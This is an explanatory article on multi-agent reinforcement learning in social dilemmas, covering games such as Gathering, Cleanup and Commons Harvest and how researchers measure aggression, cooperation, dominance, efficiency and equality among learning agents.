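# Measuring social behaviour beyond reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

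## Learning agents with conflicting interests

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. The usual measure of success is how much reward each agent collects. This works well for a single agent but misses much of what happens in a group. Two agents collect the same total of a hundred apples whether they take fifty each or one drives the other away and takes them all. Researchers therefore also count what the agents do, such as how often they attack or how much shared work they take on, and then change the environment to see how the counts change. The approach took shape when Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on two small video games at the London laboratory DeepMind. The approach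 combines reinforcement learning with older work in game theory.

### Reward, return and the Markov game

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step it observes some of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is often zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, usually a neural network. Learning adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more frequent. The return is the total reward that one agent collects in an episode, meaning one run of the game from start to reset:

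$$R^i = r^i_1 + r^i_2 + \dots + r^i_T$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent *i* at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed factor less than one. Leibo and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 by default, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for a little over a third of an immediate one. Discounting matters for conflict because an agent that drives off a rival benefits only later, when it can gather apples undisturbed.

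A Markov game extends this setup to several agents. It has a set of states (for example, where the agents stand and which apples are ripe), and each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. In most of the games below, agents see only the part of the map around them.

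The simplest way to train such a group is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The agents in the 2017 experiments learned this way, without reasoning about what the other agent was learning. Each had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward to expect after each possible action. At first the agents chose every action at random, but the share of random actions fell to one in ten over training. The rest of the time, they took the action with the highest estimate.

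*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) had already noted that ignoring the other players is defensible while their behaviour is fixed, but can fail once they adapt. To an independent learner, a partner's learning looks like continual change in the environment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have changed. A change in one agent's return is therefore weak evidence that the agent's own behaviour has changed.

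### Social dilemmas

Agents in a Markov game may share one reward, compete for a fixed total, or have interests that partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed case in which all agents do better if all cooperate, yet individuals have a reason to defect.

Its smallest model is a matrix game, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff. (R without a superscript is a cell of this table, not an agent's return.) Leibo and colleagues took over four conditions from earlier work by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

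1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The first three conditions make cooperation worthwhile, and the fourth gives players a reason to defect. Game theorists call T > R greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear, because a player who expects defection does better by defecting too. Both terms refer only to the ordering of payoffs, not to emotions.

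Three games have become the standard examples. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
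|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma all use the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and differ only in which outcome gets which payoff. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) sorts the games into a grid by motive. Greed alone gives Chicken (T > R > S > P), fear alone gives the Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S), both together give the Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S), and a game with neither motive is not a dilemma.

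A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If players do not randomise, the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection. Each player gets 1 there and would drop to 0 by switching to cooperation. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by defecting. The Stag Hunt has two such equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a pair that starts in mutual defection stays there unless both switch together. In Chicken's equilibria, one player defects and the other cooperates, because cooperating against a defector earns 1 and defecting earns 0.

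A group can therefore be stuck because the good outcome is unstable, or because it is stable but no single player can reach it. Shared natural resources often produce the first problem. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes harvesters who gain nothing privately from restraint and are still harmed by everyone else's harvesting, so even a harvester who understands the problem cannot solve it alone.

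For Markov games, the same idea applies to whole policies. With several learners, no single policy is best because the return from each depends on the others, so equilibrium replaces optimality. A social equilibrium here means a stable pattern of group behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) proved, assuming a conjecture about how hard equilibria are to compute, that independent learners cannot, in general, reach accurate equilibria quickly, even under a looser definition than Nash's. So if trained agents' behaviour stops changing, it is at best a candidate for an equilibrium.

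*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) counts a Markov game as a social dilemma when its price of anarchy, the ratio of the best welfare the group could reach to its welfare in equilibrium, exceeds one. This definition is attractive because it doesn't require labelling any behaviour as cooperative, but like other definitions based on equilibria, it requires finding the equilibria first.

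### Why cooperation belongs to a policy

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates or defects by choosing a single action. In a game played on a map, a step forward may take an agent towards an apple, towards a partner who needs help or into position for an attack, so the step itself is neither cooperative nor hostile. Leibo and colleagues argued that the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" apply to policies, which carry out a strategic choice over many steps. They also listed other features that matrix games leave out. Players see only part of the situation, and each can watch what the other is starting to do and respond. They must also learn how to cooperate or defect while learning whether to, and cooperation may be much harder to learn than defection, or the reverse.

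Cooperation on a map also comes in degrees, since an agent may fire at its rival constantly, occasionally, or never. The 2017 paper therefore uses a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. A sequential social dilemma is then a Markov game, together with its sets of cooperative and defecting policies, in which the average returns from playing these policies against each other satisfy the four inequalities. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses, this definition means that researchers measure whether a game is a dilemma rather than assume it. The result also depends on the researcher's choices, since a game might satisfy the inequalities under one measure of aggressiveness but not under another.

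Later definitions set different conditions. For groups of any size, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compared the average returns of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators varies. They kept counterparts of the first, second and fourth conditions but dropped the third, so a game can still qualify if players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, apply that version to language-model agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires that the group do better whenever an agent cooperates than when it defects. If that must hold whatever the others do, the definition excludes some games that pass the 2017 test, such as a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where the pair's total falls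 from 4 to 3 if one of two defectors cooperates instead.

### Four recurring environments

Most experiments in this field use the same few grid worlds. Agents move and turn, and in most of these worlds they can also fire some kind of beam. An episode typically lasts about a thousand steps.

**Gathering** is a two-player game in which players collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Two hits from a player's beam remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The peaceful policy is simpler to carry out because it can largely ignore the other player, whereas an attacker has to aim.

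In **Wolfpack**, by contrast, two wolves chase a prey, and when either one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward. A joint capture can bring a larger reward than a lone one. A wolf can defect by hunting alone, without attending to its partner, but cooperating requires coordination, whether the wolves meet before the chase or one waits beside the prey for the other.

**Commons Harvest** is also about apples, but here the supply can die out. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a widely used suite of test games, an eaten apple grows back with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three other apples remain within two squares. The probability is 0.005 with two apples nearby, 0.001 with one, and zero with none, so a patch picked bare never recovers during the episode. An agent harvesting alone has no reason to take the last apple of a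 patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent harvesting alongside others has a reason to take it sooner, because another agent may take it first. The version by Perolat and colleagues adds a beam that takes any agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps.

**Cleanup** (also written Clean Up) is a public goods game, in which some agents must give up reward to provide something that all can use. Apples grow in a field while waste collects in a river some distance away. As waste builds up, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. In the rules of Hughes and colleagues, the game starts with slightly more waste than it takes to stop growth, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning gives no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples. An agent that stays in the field and lets others clean is free-riding, and if every agent does this, none of them gets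 any reward.

Environments with the same name can have different rules in different papers. Hughes and colleagues gave Commons Harvest regrowth rates two to five times those in Melting Pot 2.0, and replaced the removal beam with a fine that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts a point for each use of the cleaning beam in Cleanup, which makes free-riding more attractive than under the 2018 rules, where cleaning takes only time. Readers can compare counts of cleaning or attacking from two papers only if the settings match.

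### Describing behaviour and prescribing it

Research on groups of learning agents has had more than one purpose, and Shoham and colleagues complained that authors often didn't state theirs. Prescriptive work examines what an agent should do, in order to produce a better algorithm. Descriptive work, as they defined it, investigates how natural agents such as people, animals or organisations learn in the presence of other learners. They wanted strong justification for the learning rule in any descriptive model.

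Leibo and colleagues took the descriptive approach but changed the question to "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" Perolat and colleagues adopted the same aim. For this purpose, a group learning to fight is a finding, though a designer of algorithms would call it a failure. A model of creatures that adapt to each other without a coordinator should also include the instability of independent learning, in which each agent's environment shifts as the others learn.

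Conclusions about people still need justification. Leibo and colleagues gave a limited one, that their type of learning is a leading candidate for how animals form habits, and they confined the model to whatever part of cooperation arises by habit. Conclusions about artificial agents that use the same algorithm need less justification, since those agents are themselves the object of study.

Returns are a poor source of data for describing how agents behave. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of several of these games, gave every environment its own behavioural measure because return alone did not capture what agents were doing. The 2017 paper had described the general method in its closing paragraph as "tracking social behavior metrics in addition to reward while manipulating parameters" of the world in which the agents learn. In Gathering, the metric is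 how often agents fire the beam, and the parameters are the time an apple takes to reappear and the time a tagged player stays out. An apple is worth 1 at every setting, but the parameters change how scarce apples are and how much an agent gains from a successful attack.

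## Counting what agents do: aggression, cooperation and resource capture

A behavioural indicator is calculated from an event log, which records each agent's position, its actions and their results at each step. To calculate the indicator, a researcher must choose which event to count, what to divide the count by and which period of play to include. Depending on these choices, the same agents can appear aggressive or peaceful.

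### Beam use in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by counting how often agents fired the beam over a period and dividing by the number of steps in which both players were in the game:

$$\text{beam-use rate} = \frac{\text{beam actions}}{\text{steps with both players in play}}$$

The denominator matters because a tagged player leaves the game for a while. Suppose an agent fires on one step in five when its rival is present and never when it is alone. If tagged players return quickly and both players are in play for 800 of the 1,000 steps, the agent fires 160 times. If they stay out longer and both are in play for only 200 steps, it fires 40 times. The raw count falls by three quarters, but the beam-use rate, measured over the steps when both are in play, is 0.2 in both cases. Leibo and colleagues varied the length of the time-out, so a raw count would have made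 agents look more peaceful under long time-outs even if their behaviour towards a rival had not changed.

The definition leaves steps when the rival is out of the denominator, but it still counts shots fired during those steps in the numerator. If the agent in the second case also fires 20 times at nothing while its rival is out, its rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though it is no more hostile.

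The rate counts shots rather than hits. Hits also depend on the attacker's aim and how well the target dodges, both of which can improve with practice, so counting them would mix willingness to attack with skill. The drawback is that the rate includes shots fired at random. Agents in Gathering choose among eight actions, so an untrained agent that acts at random fires on one step in eight, a rate of 0.125. At the end of training, a tenth of actions are still random, so an agent that never chooses to fire would still have a rate of about 0.0125 if researchers measured it while it was exploring. Leibo and colleagues reported rates after 40 million steps of training, when most of the early randomness had gone.

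Another possible denominator is the number of chances to hit someone. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) defines a sanctioning opportunity as a situation in which one agent can reward or punish another, which in its games requires the other agent to be within range of the beam. If the first agent punishes with its next action, the paper calls this a disapproval event. Dividing disapproval events by opportunities gives the share of chances that an agent takes. Two agents might each fire 20 times in 400 shared steps, a beam-use rate of 0.05, always with their rival in range. If one had its rival in range for 25 steps and the other for 200, the first took 80% of its chances and the second 10%. This measure also has a weakness, because an agent that hunts its rival across the map creates many of its own opportunities, and the hunting itself doesn't count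 as aggression.

### Wolves per capture

In Wolfpack, the event is a capture, which occurs when a wolf touches the prey. The indicator is the average number of wolves within the capture radius per capture, counting one or two each time. If both wolves are present at seven captures out of ten, the average is 1.7. Leibo and colleagues plotted two minus this average, which is the share of captures made by a lone wolf, here 0.3.

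The indicator divides by captures rather than time, so it describes how the wolves hunt but not how much they catch. A pair that makes two captures in an episode, both together, scores 2, while a pair that makes forty, thirty of them together, scores only 1.75 despite making fifteen times as many joint captures. The average is undefined for a pair that never catches anything.

The score also depends on the radius. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when the radius was larger, and took this as a sign of more cooperation. Some of the increase could be automatic, however, since a wider circle will more often include a second wolf that happens to be nearby. To check whether the wolves really were closer together, researchers can use the logged positions to recount the wolves at each capture, applying one fixed radius to every setting regardless of the radius the game used to assign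 rewards.

### From a score to a label

Suppose the two thresholds in the 2017 definition of a sequential social dilemma are beam-use rates of 0.05 and 0.15, and four policies have rates of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.22. The first two count as cooperative, the last counts as defecting, and the researcher leaves out the policy at 0.09. The gap between the thresholds is useful because a rate estimated from a limited number of episodes is noisy. With a single cut-off at 0.1, the policy at 0.09 would count as cooperative but could easily count as defecting when measured again.

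The definition treats aggressiveness as a property of a policy, but how often an agent uses its beam may also depend on its partners. For example, an agent that only fires back will look peaceful unless its partner is aggressive. The thresholds are therefore meaningful only if every policy faces the same partners in the same version of the game.

Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by the environment they were trained in. For the game Gathering, they classed policies trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperative, and those trained with scarce apples and long time-outs as defecting. For *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues labelled policies by the reward used in training. Agents trained on a common reward, shared by the whole group, served as cooperators, and agents trained on their own rewards served as defectors. Both methods are convenient and probably pick out the right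 policies on average, but only a behavioural score can confirm that a particular agent acts as its label suggests.

### Who does the work

A count of contributions suits public goods games. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues counted the waste cells each agent cleaned. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) applies the same idea to single actions, giving an action a "niceness" of 1 if it removes waste and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the beam-use rate, this measure doesn't count failed attempts, so an agent gets no credit for aiming its cleaning beam at clear water.

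That paper also uses the score inside a metric-matching agent, which imitates its partner's behaviour and judges how nice the partner is by the number of contributions it makes. Ordinary learners playing alongside these imitators contributed more, and the groups earned far more than groups of selfish agents. The imitator's own cleaning is weak evidence of cooperation because its designers built the count into it, so the better evidence is the cleaning done by its partner, which learned only from its reward.

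The amount of waste available limits how many cells agents can clean. Under Hughes and colleagues' rules, a new waste cell appears with probability 0.5 per step until the river is saturated, so agents can remove about 500 cells per thousand steps, plus any present at the start. Once a few agents keep up with that inflow, another willing cleaner finds little to remove, and its low count reflects a shortage of waste.

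A total also leaves open who did the work. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shares its cleaning by the effective number of cleaners:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is agent *i*'s share of all the waste tiles the team cleared. If five agents contribute equally, each share is 0.2, the squared shares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.4, and the effective number is 2.5. All five agents still clean, but the work is as concentrated as if 2.5 agents shared it equally. If one agent does everything, the effective number is 1.

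Because the formula uses only shares, it does not measure how much work is done. Five agents that clear one tile each score the maximum of 5 even if the river fills up. A fall in the effective number can mean either that some agents have stopped contributing or that the team has divided its labour between cleaners and harvesters. Guo and colleagues used total cleaning to separate these cases. If the total holds up while the number falls, the team has specialised, and if both fall, agents are free-riding. In the Cleanup experiments of Hughes and colleagues, some groups of five settled on two agents that consistently cleaned large amounts, and these groups earned a large collective return. If the other three agents did no cleaning, the effective number was at most 2 even though the group had largely solved its problem.

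Even then, a steady total doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, because the two cleaners may be earning much less than the three harvesters. Checking this requires looking at how the returns are distributed.

### Holding territory

Agents can also capture a resource by keeping others away from it. Perolat and colleagues looked for this by measuring each agent's range size, which is the variance of its position, or its average squared distance from its own average location. An agent that stays in one corner therefore has a smaller range than one that roams the whole map.

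In one experiment with a harvesting game, only one of twelve agents had the tagging beam. Over repeated runs, that agent covered a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It used the beam to keep the others out of an area and generally kept the apples there growing, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. The agent with the beam had learned to leave some apples because it could expect to eat them later.

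The range measure would be weak evidence on its own. An agent that hardly moves because it has learned nothing also has a small range. The measure can also be large for an agent that guards two patches far apart. Along a line of 21 squares, an agent that divides its time equally between the two end squares has a variance of 100, while one that wanders evenly over all 21 has a variance of about 37. Variance also leaves out the other agents' positions, so it cannot show that any of them were kept out. The case for territory in this experiment rests on the small range together with the higher return, the healthier stock of apples inside the area and recordings of the tagger driving others away. A more direct indicator would be the time other agents spend inside the supposed territory, compared with the time they spend there when the owner has no beam.

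### Dominance

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) adapts measures that biologists use for pecking orders among hens. Its game, Chicken Coop, has no map. Six agents form random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, choosing between "hawk" and "dove". Each agent observes only which opponent it has drawn. When a hawk faces a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

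An agent's aggressiveness is the fraction of rounds in which it plays hawk. Rachum and colleagues computed it separately for each pair, using only the rounds in which those two agents met, and called the absolute difference between the two scores the pair's rapport. If one agent's aggressiveness exceeds the other's by more than 0.55, the first is dominant and the second subordinate. For example, if Agent A plays hawk against B in 90% of their rounds and B plays hawk against A in 10%, their rapport is 0.8 and A dominates B. Two agents that always play hawk against each other have a rapport of zero, as do two that never do, so distinguishing these cases requires the underlying rates.

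Aggressiveness has to be measured separately for each pair of agents here. A middle-ranking agent that always plays hawk against two of its opponents and dove against the other three is completely consistent towards each one, but its overall aggressiveness of about 0.4 could also come from an agent that chooses almost at random.

The researchers trained 300 populations, and nearly all the pairs they examined settled into a clear relationship. The populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Which agent ended up on top seems to have been nearly random, since six agents have 720 possible linear orders, and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 distinct orders on average.

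Rachum and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflected relationships. Rapport fell as they added more noise to the agents' view of who their opponent was, which suggests that the pattern depends on recognising individuals. They also placed trained agents among untrained newcomers. In groups with two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those in the original hierarchy, compared with about half expected by chance. The newcomers could learn their places in the hierarchy because each trained agent kept playing hawk against the agents it had dominated before.

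The comparison with animals is less convincing. The researchers compared groups of twelve agents with groups of twelve male mice on rank linearity, which measures how often a single individual holds a given rank in the hierarchy outright. In both, cycles were rarest at the top and bottom. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents most closely resemble the mice, so the degree of resemblance isn't independent evidence.

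Group return would not have shown any of this. Every pair with a settled order earns 5 − 2 = 3 per round whichever agent is dominant, so all 720 linear orders give the same total. Two agents that took turns playing hawk would also earn 3 per round between them, with no hierarchy. Individual returns show which agents rank highest, but not which opponents each agent dominates.

### SocialJax's indicators and its returns

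The indicators that Guo and colleagues designed for *SocialJax* are all simple counts.

| Environment | Main rule | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Any coin pays its collector 1; taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | Own-colour coins collected |
| Commons Harvest | Apples regrow faster near other apples | Apples left on the map |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if the river is clean enough | Water tiles cleaned |
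| Coop Mining | Iron pays a lone miner 1; gold pays 8 to each of two to four miners who work together | Gold mined |
| Mushrooms | A red mushroom pays its eater 1; a blue one pays 3, split among everyone else | Blue mushrooms eaten |
| Gift Refinement | A token triples when an agent gives it away | Tokens received |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents gather "cooperate" or "defect" resources, which set their payoffs when they meet | "Cooperate" resources collected |

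Some of these measures describe individual behaviour better than others. The number of blue mushrooms an agent eats is a good measure of personal sacrifice, because the eater gets no reward and has to stand still for 20 steps to digest. The number of tokens an agent receives depends on how generous the other agents are. The number of apples left on the map describes the whole group's environment and can't be attributed to any single agent.

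In Coins, an agent that takes 40 coins of its own colour and none of its partner's has the same own-colour count as one that takes 40 of each, although the second agent reduces its partner's return by 80 points. Dividing by all the coins each agent took would separate them, at 100% and 50%. The indicator works better for the pair as a whole. A coin of the right colour adds 1 to the pair's total and one of the wrong colour lowers it by 1 (1 − 2 = −1), so two agents that take every coin they can reach should have a total near zero. This fits the measured collective returns, which were about 12 for selfish agents and 162 for altruistic ones.

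These altruistic agents were trained by a method called social value orientation. It compares the average reward of the other agents, $\bar r_{-i}$, with the agent's own reward, $r_i$, and expresses the balance as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty, in addition to its ordinary reward, for deviating from that angle. A target of 0° makes the agent an individualist, and a target of 90° makes it an altruist. An altruist meets its target exactly when others receive rewards and it receives none.

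In Harvest: Open, a version of Commons Harvest without internal walls, the individualists earned about 80, the altruists about 255, and agents trained on a common reward 420. The indicator correctly separated the selfish schemes from the cooperative ones, since selfish agents left far fewer apples on the map, but it is much less helpful for comparing cooperative schemes with each other. As Guo and colleagues explain, leaving apples uneaten can reduce the efficiency of the harvest and so the group's return, and agents that never eat would keep the score high. The altruists' training gives them a reason to leave too many apples, because eating one moves them away from their target angle. Agents on a common reward gain from every apple that anyone eats, so they have no reason to leave apples uneaten except to allow regrowth.

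The number of apples left on the map measures restraint, and more restraint is better only up to a point. The time of the count also matters, because an uneaten apple has no value once the episode ends. A group that managed its patches well for 950 steps and ate everything in the last 50 would look greedy in a count taken at the final step. A group's return can be equally low whether it destroyed its patches or hardly touched them. Using the return and the apple count together distinguishes these failures, since only the second group has many apples left.

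In Coop Mining, groups can earn similar returns while behaving differently. Guo and colleagues trained some groups with reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a fixed part of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. These groups earned 741, 2% more than the 726 earned by groups trained on a common reward. The similar returns do not show that the groups mined in the same way, because a group can make up for less gold with more iron. A piece of gold mined by two agents brings the group 16, the same as sixteen pieces of iron mined by agents working alone.

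The gold count does not show how much the agents cooperated either, because two to four of them can share a piece. Ten pieces mined by four agents each and twenty pieces mined by two each both bring in a total reward of 320. Counting pieces gives the first group half the score of the second, although its agents worked together in larger teams. Counting every miner who takes part in each piece gives both groups a score of 40. A reader needs to know which count the researchers used before comparing two groups.

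### When an attack protects the group

Beam use seems easy to interpret in Gathering, where the only reason to fire is to get rid of a competitor. In other games, the same action can help the group. Hughes and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that dislike inequality, using a model of human preferences by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

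Here *N* is the number of agents and $r_i$ is the reward of agent *i*. The α term lowers an agent's utility when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when the agent has more than others, which are simple forms of envy and guilt. Since agents eat their apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues replaced the rewards in both comparisons with running totals that give older rewards progressively less weight.

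In the Harvest game, spending 1 point to fine another agent 50 brings an ordinary agent no immediate benefit, but it can immediately improve an envious agent's utility. If one of five agents with α = 5, the value that worked best, is 10 points ahead of the other four, who are level, envy lowers the utility of each of those four by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5. An agent that fines the leader loses 1 point and falls 1 point behind each of the other three, which lowers its utility by another 5/4 × 3 = 3.75, but the leader is no longer ahead. Its utility for that step is −4.75 instead of −12.5.

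In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. When another agent harvests too fast and gets ahead, the envious agent fines it, and it learns to hold back. Effective policing did not develop when the envy signal was delayed so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting. Guilt did little in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. In Cleanup, guilt led agents to clean, but envy did not, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

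Frequent beam use in this Harvest group thus helps sustain the apples, and a researcher who counted it as defection would misclassify the most useful agent. The words used for the action already carry an interpretation. The same kind of action counts as aggression in Leibo and colleagues' paper, as a fine in Hughes and colleagues', and as disapproval in the work on social norms. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, tagging could protect the apples even if no agent learned from it, because a tagged agent can't harvest for 25 steps.

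Researchers can distinguish these functions by recording what the target was doing just before the shot. If the beam serves as punishment, it should mostly hit agents that have just taken apples from a thin patch. If it protects a territory, it should hit whoever enters, however carefully they harvest. If agents use it simply to compete for apples, it should hit whoever is nearest to them. In their theoretical explanation, Hughes and colleagues assume that defectors receive more of the fines than others. They give reasons to expect this, for example that agents that police others avoid one another because of the risk of retaliation, but counting fines by type of target would test the assumption directly.

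Policing also lowered the group's collective return, because each successful fine takes away 51 points, the equivalent of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues compared the number of apples eaten with the collective return and found that the group had lost huge amounts to fines. Judged by return alone, the harvest would have looked much smaller than it was.

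## Measuring group outcomes: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Counts of attacks or cleaning measure what individual agents do. To measure how a whole group fares, many researchers use four social outcome metrics that Perolat and colleagues introduced with their harvesting game. They used four because they thought no single number could describe the state of a group whose members' interests partly conflict.

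Suppose two groups of four agents each play a harvesting game for 1,000 steps, where each apple is worth 1. In the even group, every agent collects 10 apples. In the lopsided group, one agent collects 37 apples and the other three collect 1 each.

### Efficiency

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of agents, $R^i$ is the return of agent *i*, *T* is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Both groups collect 40 apples in 1,000 steps, so both have an efficiency of 0.04. Efficiency falls when agents exhaust the apples or lose points to fines, and it stays the same when reward passes from one agent to another.

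The efficiency metric does not compare a group's result with the best possible one, despite its name. A score of 0.04 could therefore be excellent on a map with few resources but terrible on a rich one.

Papers also scale the total differently. Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula adds up the players' returns without dividing by *N*. Dividing by *N* would give both groups 0.01. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, report the average return per agent for the whole episode, which would be 10 here. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the total number of apples eaten, which would be 40. Readers who know *N* and *T* can convert between these figures, unless the game has fines or other costs, which a count of apples leaves out.

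### Equality

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N\,(R^1 + \dots + R^N)}$$

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Its numerator is the sum of the gaps between the returns of all pairs of agents, counting each pair once. The even group has no gaps, so its equality is 1. In the lopsided group, the leader is 36 apples ahead of each of the other three, so the gaps add up to 3 × 36 = 108. The denominator is 4 × 40 = 160, so the Gini coefficient is 0.675 and equality is 0.325.

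Equality rises when some reward passes from a richer agent to a poorer one without reversing their order, and also when every agent gains the same amount. Ten extra apples for each agent in the lopsided group would raise its score to about 0.66, although the leader would still be 36 apples ahead. Doubling every agent's return does not change the score.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports two results for Cleanup that differ much as the even and lopsided groups do. One language model wrote the policies of ten agents as code, and a second model revised the first model's instructions and tools. When the second model's goal was the group's total reward, efficiency was 3.20 and equality 0.55, and the worst-off agent ended with −211 points. When its goal was the return of the worst-off agent, efficiency was 3.16 and equality 0.98, and the worst-off agent earned 290. Some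 agents always cleaned under the first goal, while agents took turns cleaning under the second. The same change of goal reduced efficiency more, by about 18%, when a different model wrote the policies.

If no return is negative, the lowest possible equality score is 1/*N*, which occurs when one agent takes everything. This limit is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for ten, so a score of 0.5 is the worst possible for two agents but near the middle of the range for ten. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replace *N* in the denominator with *N* − 1, which makes the lower limit 0 for groups of any size. Their version would give the lopsided group 0.1 instead of 0.325, so equality scores from different papers may not be comparable either.

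The equality score loses its meaning once returns can be negative. If two agents have returns of 5 and −4, the gap is 9 and the total is 1, so equality is 1 − 9/(2 × 1) = −3.5. If both agents lose one more point, the gap is still 9 but the total is −1, and equality rises to 5.5. The score is undefined when the total is exactly zero. Near zero, it depends mostly on the size and sign of the total and little on how the agents share it.

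In the Cleanup game of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where language models write the agents' policies, agents lose a point for cleaning and the penalty beam takes 50 points from its target. One set of policies has an average equality of −3.06, with scores from −15.9 to 1.00. The paper's instructions to the language models describe negative values as "highly unequal", but a policy that scores −15.9 does not necessarily share rewards less equally than one that scores −3. Equality can also be perfect when every agent does badly. In one run that Gallego reports, all the agents cleaned and none ate, so they lost an average of 287 points each, with an equality of 1.00. The return of the worst-off agent is easier to interpret in such cases, although it doesn't measure how the others did.

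The formulas for the other three metrics include an average over episodes, but the formula for equality does not, so researchers must choose whether to score each episode and average the scores, or to average each agent's returns first and then compute equality. Suppose the agents in the lopsided group take turns as leader. Every episode scores 0.325, so averaging the scores gives 0.325. But after four episodes each agent has 40 apples, so averaging the returns first gives 1.

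Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents on maps with walled regions and found that equality was lower where a region had a single entrance, which made it easier to keep others out. They then followed the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when apples grew faster in one region than in the others.

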